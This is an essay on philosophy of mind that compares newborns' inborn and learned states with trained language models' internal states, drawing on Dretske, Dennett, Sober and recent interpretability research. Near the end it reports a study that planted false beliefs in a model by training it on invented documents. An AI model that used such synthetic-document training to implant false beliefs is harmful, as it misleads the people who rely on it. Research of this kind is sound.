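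### A face and a voice

When a newborn follows a face minutes after birth, the pattern of the face triggers the movement. The structuring cause is whatever connected the pattern-detecting part of the baby's visual system to its eyes and neck, and it made that connection before the baby had seen a face. On Dretske's view, the baby's state may represent a face, but it is not a belief.

In DeCasper and Fifer's 1980 experiment, by contrast, newborns changed the timing of their sucking to hear their mother's voice. The experimenters tested ten babies less than three days old. Newborns suck in bursts separated by pauses, so the experimenters first measured each baby's typical pause. For five babies, a burst after a longer pause than usual then turned on a recording of their mother reading a Dr. Seuss story, and a burst after a shorter pause turned on a recording of another baby's mother. For the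 other five, the arrangement was reversed. Eight of the ten babies changed their pauses in the direction that let them hear more of their own mother.

The babies must have learned to recognise their mothers' voices mostly before birth, because they had spent at most 12 hours with their mothers since then (Moon, Zernzach and Kuhl, 2015, *Mothers say "baby" and their newborns do not choose to listen*). *Effects of experience on fetal voice recognition* reports that fetuses' hearts beat faster when they heard a recording of their mother and slower when they heard a stranger. But nothing in the womb could have taught a baby that the length of its pauses would control a tape.

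This experiment does not quite match Dretske's rat example, because the mother's voice was the reward, like the food, and not a signal, like the light. DeCasper and Fifer's second experiment is a closer match. Sixteen newborns heard a tone that alternated with silence. For half of them, sucking during the tone brought the mother's voice and sucking during the silence brought another woman's. For the other half, this was reversed. In the first third of the session, the babies were equally likely to suck in either period. By the last third, they sucked about 24% more often in the periods when sucking brought their mother's voice.

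The tone has the same role here as the light. Dretske would say that the state indicating the tone came to control the baby's sucking because of what it indicated, so the baby is a candidate for believing that the tone is on. He identifies the simplest kind of desire with a tendency to form such connections when a certain result follows, so the baby also wants to hear the voice. The two groups are good evidence for step 3 because they heard the same tone, but their sucking changed according to what it signified for each group. A general liking for sucking to tones would have affected both groups alike.

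These samples were small. Later studies have found the same preference for the mother's voice, with recordings of ordinary conversation as well as nursery rhymes, but it does not appear under all conditions. Moon and colleagues let 36 newborns control recordings of the word "baby". The babies averaged 28.7 sucks a minute when sucking produced their mother's voice and 27.0 when it produced a stranger's, but the difference was not significant. Earlier recordings of brain activity had shown that newborns can recognise their mother from this word alone. Moon and colleagues suggest that one word was not rewarding enough to make the babies change what they were doing. If so, newborns can recognise their mother's voice without wanting to hear it enough to change their sucking.

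### Does selection explain why this baby follows faces?

One could object to step 4 that selection plays the same role in moths as reward does in rats. Ancestral moths survived better if they had a state that indicated bats and caused a dive, and today's moths dive as a result. The fact that the state indicated bats would then help explain why it causes a dive, though over generations rather than within one life.

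Dretske's answer relies on a claim by Elliott Sober. Suppose a school admits to a certain class only children who can already read. The admissions policy explains why everyone in the room can read, but it does not explain why any particular child can. To explain that, we would have to ask who taught the child. Sober thinks natural selection is similar. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* states the view that selection changes how common traits are in a population but does not produce the traits of any individual. If so, selection explains why there are only bat-dodging moths in the woods, while inheritance and development explain why a particular moth dodges bats.

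Karen Neander objected that selection is cumulative, whereas the school admits each class only once. Suppose that following faces requires two mutations. If the first is useful by itself, selection makes it common, and the second is then much more likely to occur in a baby that already has the first. Selection therefore makes babies with both mutations more likely to exist, as well as preserving them once they do.

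Sober replied that explaining why someone exists does not always explain why they have their traits. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) quotes his analogy: his sweet tooth explains why the waiter brings him a dessert, but not why he gets cake rather than ice cream. Similarly, if selection had favoured ignoring faces, the parents of a particular face-following baby might never have been born. The baby would then not have existed, rather than existed without the trait. This assumes that the baby could not have had different parents, which some of Sober's critics dispute.

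Birch grants that assumption but attacks the principle behind the argument. Sober's principle is that a cause helps to explain why one thing happened rather than another only if the other thing would have happened without that cause. But suppose I fail to get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Fixing either problem alone would not have got me to Paris, yet both help to explain why I am in London rather than Paris.

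The principle also has an absurd result in biology. Suppose a dark moth has dark parents, in a place where pale moths always die before they can breed. If the parents had carried the gene for pale wings, they would not have had pale offspring, because they would have died before breeding. By Sober's principle, the parents' genes would not help to explain why the moth is dark.

Birch prefers a test from the philosopher Michael Strevens. To explain why a fish has gills rather than lungs, we imagine the most plausible way it could have had lungs and ask what would have had to be different. Fish partway between the two would have done badly under the actual selection pressures, so those pressures would have had to change. Selection therefore helps explain why this particular fish has gills.

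Whether selection helps explain a newborn's traits depends on what we compare the newborn with. If we ask why a baby follows faces rather than ignoring them, the most plausible alternative may be that a new mutation or an accident of development disrupted the circuit. This could have happened under the same selection, so selection does not help explain the contrast. But if we ask why the baby has a circuit suited to faces rather than an equally complex one suited to the cries of bats, selection clearly does help. Cheng, in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, thinks Sober's side and Neander's side disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Sober's side wants to explain one contrast, while Neander's side wants to explain the whole fact that an organism has a trait. Cheng still thinks Sober's claim has exceptions, for example when organisms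 acquire genes from organisms other than their parents.

Dretske needs Sober to be right about instinct. If selection helps to explain why this moth's state makes it dive, and selection favoured that connection because such states indicated bats, then what they indicated helps to explain what an individual does by instinct. Step 4 would then no longer separate instinct from learning. *What Darwin Got Wrong* makes the separation look even more doubtful, since it treats the theory of natural selection and B. F. Skinner's theory of learning by reward as versions of the same kind of theory.

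Dretske could fall back on the weaker claim that only learning makes a creature's behaviour depend on what its states have indicated in its own life. Escaping a bat leaves a moth's internal connections as they were, whereas hearing its mother's voice after sucking may change a baby's. This difference is real even if Sober is wrong, but Dretske would have to say why belief requires this kind of dependence. A good reason is that beliefs respond to evidence, and the evidence available to a creature's ancestors may be out of date.

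### Problems with the account of learning

Dretske's contrast also fails if his account of learning is wrong. Lockery and Stich first checked that account against what neuroscientists knew about *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. If one touch-sensitive nerve cell repeatedly fires along with a shock to the tail, the gill later responds more strongly to that cell, but not to another that fired without a shock. As Dretske's account predicts, the connection from the cell that indicated the relevant touch grows stronger.

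This success is awkward for Dretske, because it implies that a trained sea slug has at least a simple form of belief. He thinks human beliefs differ mainly in belonging to a much richer network. But a newborn who had formed only a habit of sucking during the tone would also count as having a belief, even if it expected nothing to follow. Learning may be necessary for belief, but the sea slug case is a good reason to think it is not enough.

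Lockery and Stich's main objection is about what such states represent. Birds that eat monarch butterflies usually find them disgusting and learn to avoid them. They then also avoid viceroys, which look like monarchs but are harmless. The state that makes a bird keep away could represent monarchs, only the disgusting monarchs, or anything that looks like a monarch. On Dretske's theory, it seems to represent only the disgusting ones, since the bird learned from those. But suppose a rat gets food for only some of its presses while the light is on. By the same reasoning, its state would represent only the flashes that went with food, although the rat cannot tell them from the others. If the state instead represents everything that triggers it, it can never be mistaken. Lockery and Stich conclude that such states are poor models of adult human beliefs, which can be about monarchs and not viceroys.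 The same problem arises for the newborn who sucks during the tone, because nothing settles whether its state is about the tone, any similar sound, or the chance to hear its mother.

Ludwig objects that a belief is not usually tied to one type of movement. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may hit you, return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on my temperament and on what else I believe and want. A theory on which a belief gets its content by coming to cause one type of movement leaves out most of what the belief can explain. This objection matters less for the newborn, whose state may control nothing but sucking, but the narrower the state's role is, the less it resembles a belief.

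Ludwig's most serious objection is that C comes to represent F too late for this to explain how C came to cause M. According to Dretske, C represents F only once it has come to cause M because it indicated F. The earlier fact that C indicated F therefore explains the connection, not the fact that C represents F. Dretske cannot simply say that to represent something is to have indicated it in the past, because then almost everything would be a representation, including tree rings. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, agrees with another critic, Lynne Rudder Baker, that the theory is circular as it stands, but thinks a more careful account of functions can rescue it.

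If Ludwig is right, step 5 does not follow from step 3. The information the baby's state carried about the tone helps explain the baby's sucking, but the content the state acquired as a result does not. The learned state would then fail the requirement in step 1, just as the inborn one does. Dretske could change the requirement so that a belief must control behaviour because of the information it carried to that individual. The newborn who learned about the tone would pass and the one who follows a face would fail, but Dretske would have given up the idea that content itself explains behaviour.

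Ludwig also asks us to imagine someone who came into existence five minutes ago. We would still explain this person's actions by citing their reasons, although they had no history of learning. Like Swampman, the example will persuade only people who trust their intuitions about such cases, but it casts doubt on the assumption that when we ask why someone opened a window, we are asking about their past.

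### Reasons the animal does not represent

Daniel Dennett offers a different account of instinct. A newly hatched cuckoo, still blind and naked, pushes its foster parents' eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the parents will then have no other chicks to feed. But the cuckoo does not need to know anything about food or competition, and it will push out other small objects too. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. They explain why selection favoured the behaviour, although nothing in the animal, and no designer, ever represented them. Browne points out that people before Darwin took the apparent intelligence of instinct as evidence that God had designed it.

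A newborn's face-following may have a rationale of this kind. Faces usually belong to people who can look after the baby, so turning towards them is a good idea. We can explain the behaviour by citing this reason without supposing that the baby has it in mind. This seems better than saying that the baby believes a caregiver is there or treating its response as pointless.

Dennett also disagrees with Dretske about learning. According to Lalor, Dennett thinks meanings never directly cause anything, but learning and evolution can both bring what a state means into line with what it does in the brain. On this view, whether a creature has beliefs does not depend on which of the two processes was responsible. Lalor thinks both philosophers concede too much. He argues that what someone intends depends partly on their skills for dealing with the world, and that it can explain actions that brain states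 alone cannot. For example, a person who wants to buy charcoal briquettes may look in the phone book, ask a dealer or walk to a shop. The movements are very different, but the same intention explains them all. Newborns have few such skills, so Lalor's proposal gives little support to the idea that they act on beliefs about faces.

### How an inborn state could become part of a belief

Dretske's argument would fail if selection explained individuals' traits, or if content did not explain learned behaviour either. We could then no longer deny that a newborn's face-following state is a belief just because it is inborn. But we would still have no positive reason to call it one, since no experiment has shown that babies combine it with different desires or use it to work anything out.

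If the argument holds, no state is a belief merely because evolution produced it, but an inborn state could become part of a belief once the baby learned to use it in a new way. Researchers could test this by replacing the tone in DeCasper and Fifer's second experiment with pictures. For half the newborns, sucking while a face-like pattern was on the screen would play the mother's voice, and sucking while a scrambled pattern was on the screen would play another woman's. The other half would have the opposite arrangement. If each group learned to suck when the picture paired with the mother's voice was showing, an inborn state that indicated the face-like pattern might have gained control of sucking through learning, a use for which evolution had not prepared it.

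This would fit the dispositional nativism that Leibniz defended. Inborn states could also contribute to desires. In 1992 Gail Walton and colleagues reported that newborns between 12 and 36 hours old sucked more to see an image of their mother's face than a stranger's. The babies had learned which face was their mother's, but an inborn interest in faces may have helped them learn it.

Further learning could make it clearer what such a state is about. Richardson explains that this is one reason Dretske thought representation requires learning. If only one cue can produce a state, the state might be about nothing more than that cue. But an animal that learns can keep adding new cues for the same thing. A baby might first respond to its mother's voice, then to her smell, and later to her face. If all three came to produce the same state, it would be more natural to say the state was about her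 than about any particular sound, smell or pattern.

The experiment with pictures would need one more control, because newborns can tell many patterns apart and might learn which picture brings the mother's voice without using whatever makes them follow faces. Experimenters could run the same test with two patterns that newborns can distinguish but have no preference between. If babies learned just as quickly with those, there would be no reason to think the inborn response to faces had become part of what they learned.

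## Does training do for a machine what evolution does for a newborn?

When a newborn follows a face, it uses connections that natural selection shaped. When it sucks to hear its mother, it also uses connections that reward has just changed. Engineers shape artificial networks through training, which has something in common with both processes. If a history of selection can help to justify saying that a newborn believes something, a history of training might do the same for a machine. This is the parity argument:

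1. If natural selection shaped a newborn's state to track something in the world, this helps to justify calling the state a belief about that thing. (Dretske rejects this, because he thought inborn states are not beliefs.)
2. Training shapes a network's states in the same way, in every respect that matters. (Anyone who thinks functions require competition between copies can reject this, because training a network usually involves no such competition.)
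3. Training can shape a network's states to track things in the world, and not just patterns in text. (*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, rejects this for current language models.)
4. It makes no difference that people designed the training and chose its goals. (The philosopher John Searle rejects this, because he thinks machines only borrow their meaning from people.)
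5. Therefore, training can help to justify calling some of a network's states beliefs about the world.

The argument concerns only what a history of evolution or training contributes to the case for attributing beliefs. To count as beliefs, a network's states would also have to do what beliefs do, just as a newborn's would.

### Borrowed meaning

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) is the classic source for the argument. Dennett starts with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into a state that we might take to mean "this is a US quarter". If a worthless metal disc puts it into the same state, it has made a mistake. Suppose someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same size, weight and material as US quarters. The machine still accepts both coins,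 but now accepting a US quarter is the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but people now use it to detect quarter-balboas.

Searle, Fodor and Dretske could all accept this, because they thought such machines have only the meaning we give them. An encyclopedia is about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it for readers. Philosophers say the encyclopedia has derived intentionality, whereas a person's thoughts have original intentionality, meaning that they are about things in their own right. Dennett imagines loading an encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions. On their view, the computer would still be a tool, even if users felt they were talking to someone.

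Dennett's second example challenges this contrast. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, so you arrange to sleep in a capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after the capsule, so you build a robot to carry it around. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and decide when to cooperate with other robots. If machines have only borrowed meaning, the robot never really plans anything, however well it protects you. But the biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's meaning is borrowed because you built it to preserve you, then ours is borrowed too, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes.

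You had a purpose in mind for the robot, whereas natural selection has no mind. Searle could say that our thoughts can't get their meaning from genes, because genes have none. Dennett accepts the difference but thinks it supports his view. He argues that if all meaning came from something that already had meaning, the chain of sources would never end, so meaning has to begin with a process that represents nothing.

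This reply explains where meaning could come from, but the robot still got its purposes from you. A commenter on Abram Demski's post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes original meaning, which no other meaning brought about, from intrinsic meaning, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The robot's meaning is not original, but it could still be intrinsic. If the robot takes a frozen lake for solid ground and sinks, it has made a mistake even if you are asleep and nobody else is watching.

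*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes a similar point about language models. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A language model also depends on people for its connection to uranium, but that doesn't mean its states are about uranium only when someone interprets them that way. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) takes the middle position that language models may refer to things, but only in a derivative way inherited from how people use language.

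Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right ones. Even if they are correct, their argument applies to a model's sentences and not necessarily to its internal states. Newborns produce no sentences, but this doesn't show that their states represent nothing. The fact that people set up a network's training is therefore a poor reason to reject the parity argument, but premises 2 and 3 still need support.

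### Is training more like evolution or learning?

Demski traces a chain in which evolution shaped humans, humans designed gradient descent, and gradient descent shaped language models. Each process can fit something to its surroundings, but in a different way.

| | Natural selection | Learning in a baby | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Inherited traits in a population | The baby's responses and the connections in its brain | The weights of one network, from step to step |
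| What is retained | Genes and whatever else parents reliably pass on | Changes in the baby's brain | The adjusted weights |
| What is optimised | Roughly, reproductive success | Often reward or accurate prediction | A score that engineers choose |
| Does one individual persist throughout? | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its error is (w − 3)², so the best value for w is 3. If w starts at 1, the error is 4 and its slope is 2(w − 3), or −4. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weight to 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4. A simple selection process might instead make two copies of the network, with weights of 0.9 and 1.1. Their errors are 4.41 and 3.61, so it would discard the first copy and make new copies of the second. Both methods approach 3, but gradient descent gets the direction from the slope, without producing the worse network.

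If a state can have a function only because it beat actual rivals, gradient descent does not provide functions, and premise 2 is false. But some theories of function require less. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, draws on Nicholas Shea's view that an outcome counts as a success if achieving it in the past helped to stabilise the behaviour that produces it. Both natural selection and learning from feedback can stabilise behaviour in this way. In the example, the weight ends up near 3 because values near 3 reduce the error. That seems to be the kind of explanation teleosemantics needs, whether or not networks with other weights ever existed.

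Networks also compete with each other, because engineers choose between designs. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that these choices count as selection at least as much as the choices behind other human artefacts do. This selection is closer to breeding than to natural selection, because the engineers know what they want.

Training a single network resembles learning because the same network persists throughout and its own errors determine how it changes. But training also resembles evolution in how much it has to build. A baby's brain already has a great deal of structure when learning begins, whereas a network usually starts with random weights and can do almost nothing.

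The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy emphasised this second resemblance in his October 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, where he called pretraining "our crappy evolution". He reasoned that a network with billions of adjustable numbers needs a lot of information to get started. Nobody is going to rerun evolution, but the internet supplies many documents to learn from. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel later that month, he gave the example of a zebra that can run within minutes of birth, an ability it could not have learned by trial and error.

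Karpathy compares what pretraining and evolution achieve, not how they work. In an interview that Willison quotes on his blog, Karpathy says engineers train these systems by having them imitate humans, not by evolution, which is why he calls them ghosts rather than animals. A newborn zebra can run because its ancestors had to, while a language model learns to write about running from what people have written about it.

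Pretraining also resembles evolution in shaping how a system learns later. Language models can pick up a task from examples in a user's message, without any change to their weights. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, researchers showed GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes that computers use for those colours, and it could then produce codes for other colour names. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe pretraining as an outer loop that improves the network's ability to learn in this way, and the use of the examples as an inner loop. Evolution can be seen as an outer loop too, since selection shaped the brain that a baby learns with, and the baby's learning as the inner loop.

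### Would a network pass a test that a newborn fails?

Whether training counts as learning matters for Dretske's argument that a state can be a belief only if it came to control an individual's behaviour because of what it indicated to that individual. A newborn's face-following state fails this test. A trained network's states seem to do better, because training connected them to the network's outputs in response to that network's own errors. By Dretske's test, a trained language model might therefore have a stronger claim to beliefs than an untaught newborn.

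Dretske seems to have been willing to accept something like this. Dennett quotes a letter in which Dretske wrote that people could in principle make an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it when they created it. The result is less striking than it sounds, because a trained sea slug and a newborn who has learned when to suck to hear its mother's voice also pass the test.

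A critic could reply that the network's states don't indicate the right things. In Dretske's sense, a state can't indicate something that isn't so, but as Williams points out, people often write about things that are absent, false or fictional. A state that responds to the word "coconut" therefore doesn't guarantee that there is a coconut near the writer. The network might pass Dretske's test for beliefs about words but not for beliefs about coconuts.

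Another problem for Dretske's test is that companies run many copies of a trained network. If each copy counts as a new individual, the copy that answers your question has never been through training, and its connections reflect what happened to a predecessor, much as a newborn's do. If all the copies count as one individual, they pass the test. It would be strange if how we count copies decided whether a copy has beliefs, since all of them do the same things with the same information. This suggests that the test puts too much weight on whose history shaped a state.

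Dennett rejects Dretske's contrast between learning and selection altogether, and he also endorses an objection from Fodor. Dretske has to separate the period when a state is acquiring its meaning from the later period when it can be mistaken, and Fodor asks what marks the change. Nothing marks it in a baby, but engineers usually stop adjusting a network's weights before people use it, so the objection is weaker for networks. The stopping point is still somewhat arbitrary, because the engineers can start again whenever they like.

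### What are a trained network's states about?

Premise 3 is that training can make a network's states track things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend it by setting two conditions for a state to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have favoured the state for carrying that information. They think language models meet the first condition indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote the models' training text. The second condition is harder to meet, since pretraining rewards a network only for predicting what comes next in a text.

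Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument appeals to fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers by standards that often include honesty. Engineers train a second network to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If people rank accurate answers higher, training favours internal states that help to produce them. They conclude that these states have the function of tracking facts. A model that often gets facts wrong could still have such states, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood.

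Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising phrases. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that recorded whether each square was empty and, if not, which player's piece was on it. When researchers altered one of these states, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. But Othello has a fixed set of pieces and exact rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that most text is much messier and that the argument probably applies only to limited subjects.

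*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that pretraining gives a language model states that represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers. It concludes that neither stage gives the model states that are about the world.

This objection has some force. If every rater wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, fine-tuning will reward "Sydney". But if raters look up each answer in an accurate atlas, the facts explain which answers they reward, even though the facts affect the rewards through the raters' beliefs. Similarly, when a child learns geography from a well-informed teacher, we don't conclude that all the child's beliefs are about the teacher's beliefs.

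The objection does not apply to all training. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of a robot's movements. They think training favours some of these systems' states because those states help the robot act successfully. Whether a robot in training manages to pick up a cup does not depend on what anyone believes about the cup. Simply attaching a language model to a robot would not have this effect, because nothing that happened to the robot would change the model.

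Dennett's drinks machine gained a new function in Panama without any change inside it. If functions depend on history, fine-tuning could likewise give many of a model's existing states a new function, even though it changes the network only slightly and pretraining produces most of the model's abilities. This depends on whether those states are still there because they help the model to answer accurately.

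Asking whether a machine's states are about words or the world is like asking whether a newborn's are about top-heavy patterns or faces. Dennett discusses a similar case, Valentino Braitenberg's suggestion about why so many animals are sensitive to left-right symmetry. Plants and landscapes rarely look symmetrical, but an animal does when it faces you. A symmetry detector's signal could therefore mean "symmetrical pattern" or, more usefully, "someone is looking at you". Dennett thinks that if the functions we can discover don't settle which meaning is right, no further fact does.

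### A network and the capital of Poland

A single step inside a language model shows how the two accounts differ. Williams describes a 2024 experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the model added a particular vector, or list of numbers, to its internal state. Without this step it would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to push the model towards "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia, although it had no effect in 37% of cases.

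Adding the vector to the model's state for a country produces a state that leads to the name of the capital. The arrangement of these states therefore corresponds to the real relation between countries and capitals. But Williams warns that such correspondences are easy to find, and that this arrangement may also correspond to how the words occur together in text. On his view, the states represent capitals only if the model's use of the correspondence with real capitals explains its success. What counts as success depends on training. A model with only pretraining succeeds when it produces a probable next word, but for one fine-tuned for accuracy, success can mean giving a true answer.

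Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and nobody has retrained the model. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, if fine-tuning gave c + v the function of tracking capitals, the state is now mistaken when it leads to "Warsaw". On the account in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, it is not yet mistaken, because neither the usual wording nor most people's beliefs have changed. We can extend the story to separate words from beliefs as well:

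| When the model answers "Warsaw" | If the state is about usual wording | If it is about what people believe | If it is about the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| After the move, before people hear of it | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| After people hear, while most text still has "Warsaw" | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| After most text has changed | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

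The unretrained model gives the same answer throughout, so we cannot tell from its answers which column is right. Williams proposes changing the model's internal states instead. The experiment would need countries, such as Australia and Nigeria, whose capital is probably not the city people mention most often with them. Researchers could shift the states to match the real capitals more closely and, separately, to match the patterns in text more closely. The change that improved the model's performance more would indicate which correspondence it was using. For a model with only pretraining, they would have to measure performance by how well it predicts text, not by how often it is right.

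Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023 with states that seemed to encode the locations of cities. When they pushed these states away from a city's real location, two models became much worse at naming the city's country, which shows that the states affected the answers. But as Williams points out, both models had only been pretrained, and the researchers scored their answers against the facts rather than the most probable text. They also did not test whether changing how well the states matched word patterns would have had a larger effect.

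A pretrained model could still use states about real capitals to predict text. To continue a story about someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capital and then choose a plausible wrong one. The claim that pretrained states represent only word statistics could therefore be true of some states but not others. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a network's states may have contents that do not match human concepts. The state for Warsaw might combine facts about the city with facts about how people write, just as a newborn's state might stand for something less specific than a face.

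### Text, survival and truth

A common objection to attributing beliefs to language models is that engineers train them to predict text, not to represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein try to refute this objection in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). People could object to innate beliefs in the same way, since natural selection favours survival and reproduction, not truth.

In their general form, both objections fail for the same reason. Each assumes that if a process does not reward truth for its own sake, the states it produces are not about the world. If that were right, a frog's visual system would represent nothing outside the frog, because selection favoured it only for helping frogs survive and reproduce. But representing the world can be a means to something else. A frog catches more flies if its visual system registers where they are, and Othello-GPT predicts moves better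 because it keeps track of the board.

The objections can still show that a process rewards errors. Suppose 80% of the texts that answer a question repeat a popular mistake and 20% give the right answer. If a network gives the mistake probability p and the right answer 1 − p, its average loss is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p). This is lowest when p is 0.8, so the best predictor will favour the mistake. Selection can likewise favour a predator detector whose alarms are usually false.

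Neither case has to involve a false belief. An animal that flees at a false alarm may only be following a cautious policy, and the network's state may represent the true fact that people usually give the mistaken answer. A predictor may even need to keep the mistake separate from the facts. If encyclopedias give the right answer and online forums repeat the mistake, it will predict better by matching its answer to the setting.

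Pretraining and natural selection differ in how they treat errors that everyone shares. If every text repeats a mistake, pretraining fully rewards the network for repeating it too. Natural selection does not depend on what anyone says. A newborn that turned away whenever something touched its cheek would get less milk, even if every adult around it thought this was the right way to feed. Selection can still favour some useful false beliefs, but it tests inborn states against the world more directly than pretraining tests a network's states. For language models, the objection is therefore strongest where people are often wrong and no later training has checked the answers against the facts.

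## Do language models act and represent the world as believers do?

Anyone can question a trained language model and observe its behavior, regardless of how training shaped it. Psychologists study newborns in much the same way, since they cannot observe the natural selection that shaped them. In 2021, Peter Hase and colleagues looked for beliefs in the language models of the time and found belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. Models have since become far more capable, and researchers have better ways of testing them.

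### Predicting choices from a single number

If a doctor thinks that a patient probably has kidney disease, we can predict that she will give a high probability if asked, order a test, and accept a bet on the result at good odds. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models' responses are consistent in this way.

They gave nine models the profiles of 500 people from a US health survey and made 16 requests about each person. In three requests, they asked how likely the person was to have chronic kidney disease, with the answer given as a number, a range or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, they asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the person. The models also handled 16 similar requests about each of 500 games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and about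 500 comparisons from social science experiments, whose results they had to forecast.

Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the model could first accept a bet that won 2 points if the person had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, or when p is above one third. In the second decision, the model had to screen anyone whose probability was at least 33.3%. In the third, it had to assume that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy person. Anyone who cares only about the expected payoff should respond to all three alike. The other sets used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. The experiment therefore combined one judgement with several goals, which nobody has yet done with newborns who follow faces.

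Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, their formula amounts to

q/(1 − q) = [ (z/(1 − z)) ÷ (t/(1 − t)) ]^b

Here q is the probability that the model outputs yes, t is its tipping point, and b measures how sharply it switches from no to yes. If t is one third and b is 3, the model outputs yes 89% of the time when z is 0.5 but 11% when z is 0.2. The formula requires a yes to become more likely as z rises, so z cannot predict every possible pattern of answers.

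They then estimated z for new cases from the three likelihood judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the judgements from the decisions in the same way. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and Smolin and Wilder conclude that it may not be useful to think of early language models as having beliefs. Using two numbers for each case instead of one did not improve the predictions.

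In a harder test, they fitted the formula to two of the subjects and two ways of posing the decision, then applied it to the remaining subject and way. For the most capable models, the ordering was still nearly perfect, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation.

A simple risk calculator could pass the easier version of this test. Suppose it calculates a person's risk from their age and weight and outputs yes whenever the risk exceeds a threshold. We could predict all its answers from a single number, but we could predict them equally well from its program, so Dennett would have no reason to call it a believer. No comparably short program would predict the answers of a system that does the same for kidney patients, werewolves and survey experiments. By Dennett's standard, that system's behaviour is much better evidence of belief than a newborn's turn towards a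 top-heavy pattern.

Smolin and Wilder are more cautious, claiming only that the idea of belief is useful for predicting what capable models do. They point out that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They tested only one-off decisions, so the idea may be less useful over a long task.

It is also unclear whether the believer would be the model or a single copy of it. For 30 cases in each subject, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate lines of reasoning and give five probability estimates after each one. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Two copies of one model can therefore reach different conclusions about the same patient, much as two doctors from the same medical school can. It seems more accurate to attribute such a judgement to the copy that reached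 it than to the model in general.

### Finding and changing beliefs inside a model

Representationalists want to know about internal states as well as behaviour. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers try to build "thought logging" systems. Such a system would use a description of a network's workings, and of its surroundings where relevant, to list what the network believes, wants and considers likely from moment to moment. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

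Chalmers stresses that knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough. A network that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have the goal of causing one.

Current methods do only part of this. Researchers can train a small program called a probe to read particular facts from a network's internal activity. Chalmers describes 2024 work by Feng and colleagues that used one probe to identify people's names, another to identify countries, and a third to detect which name went with which country. Together, the probes showed that a model had registered that Greg lives in Italy. This is the kind of structure that Starzak and Newen look for in animals. But a probe finds only the kinds of fact that researchers trained it to find, and finding a fact doesn't show that the model uses it.

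Researchers can study use by changing what a model seems to believe and seeing what else changes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, they trained a copy of the model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents in which the claim was true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They then gave it tasks to which the claim was only indirectly relevant. For the cake claim, these included writing code for a smart oven and estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The trained models generally relied on the false claims in such tasks, so they were combining the claims with other information.

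Most of the claims also survived four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. Absurd claims held up less well. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

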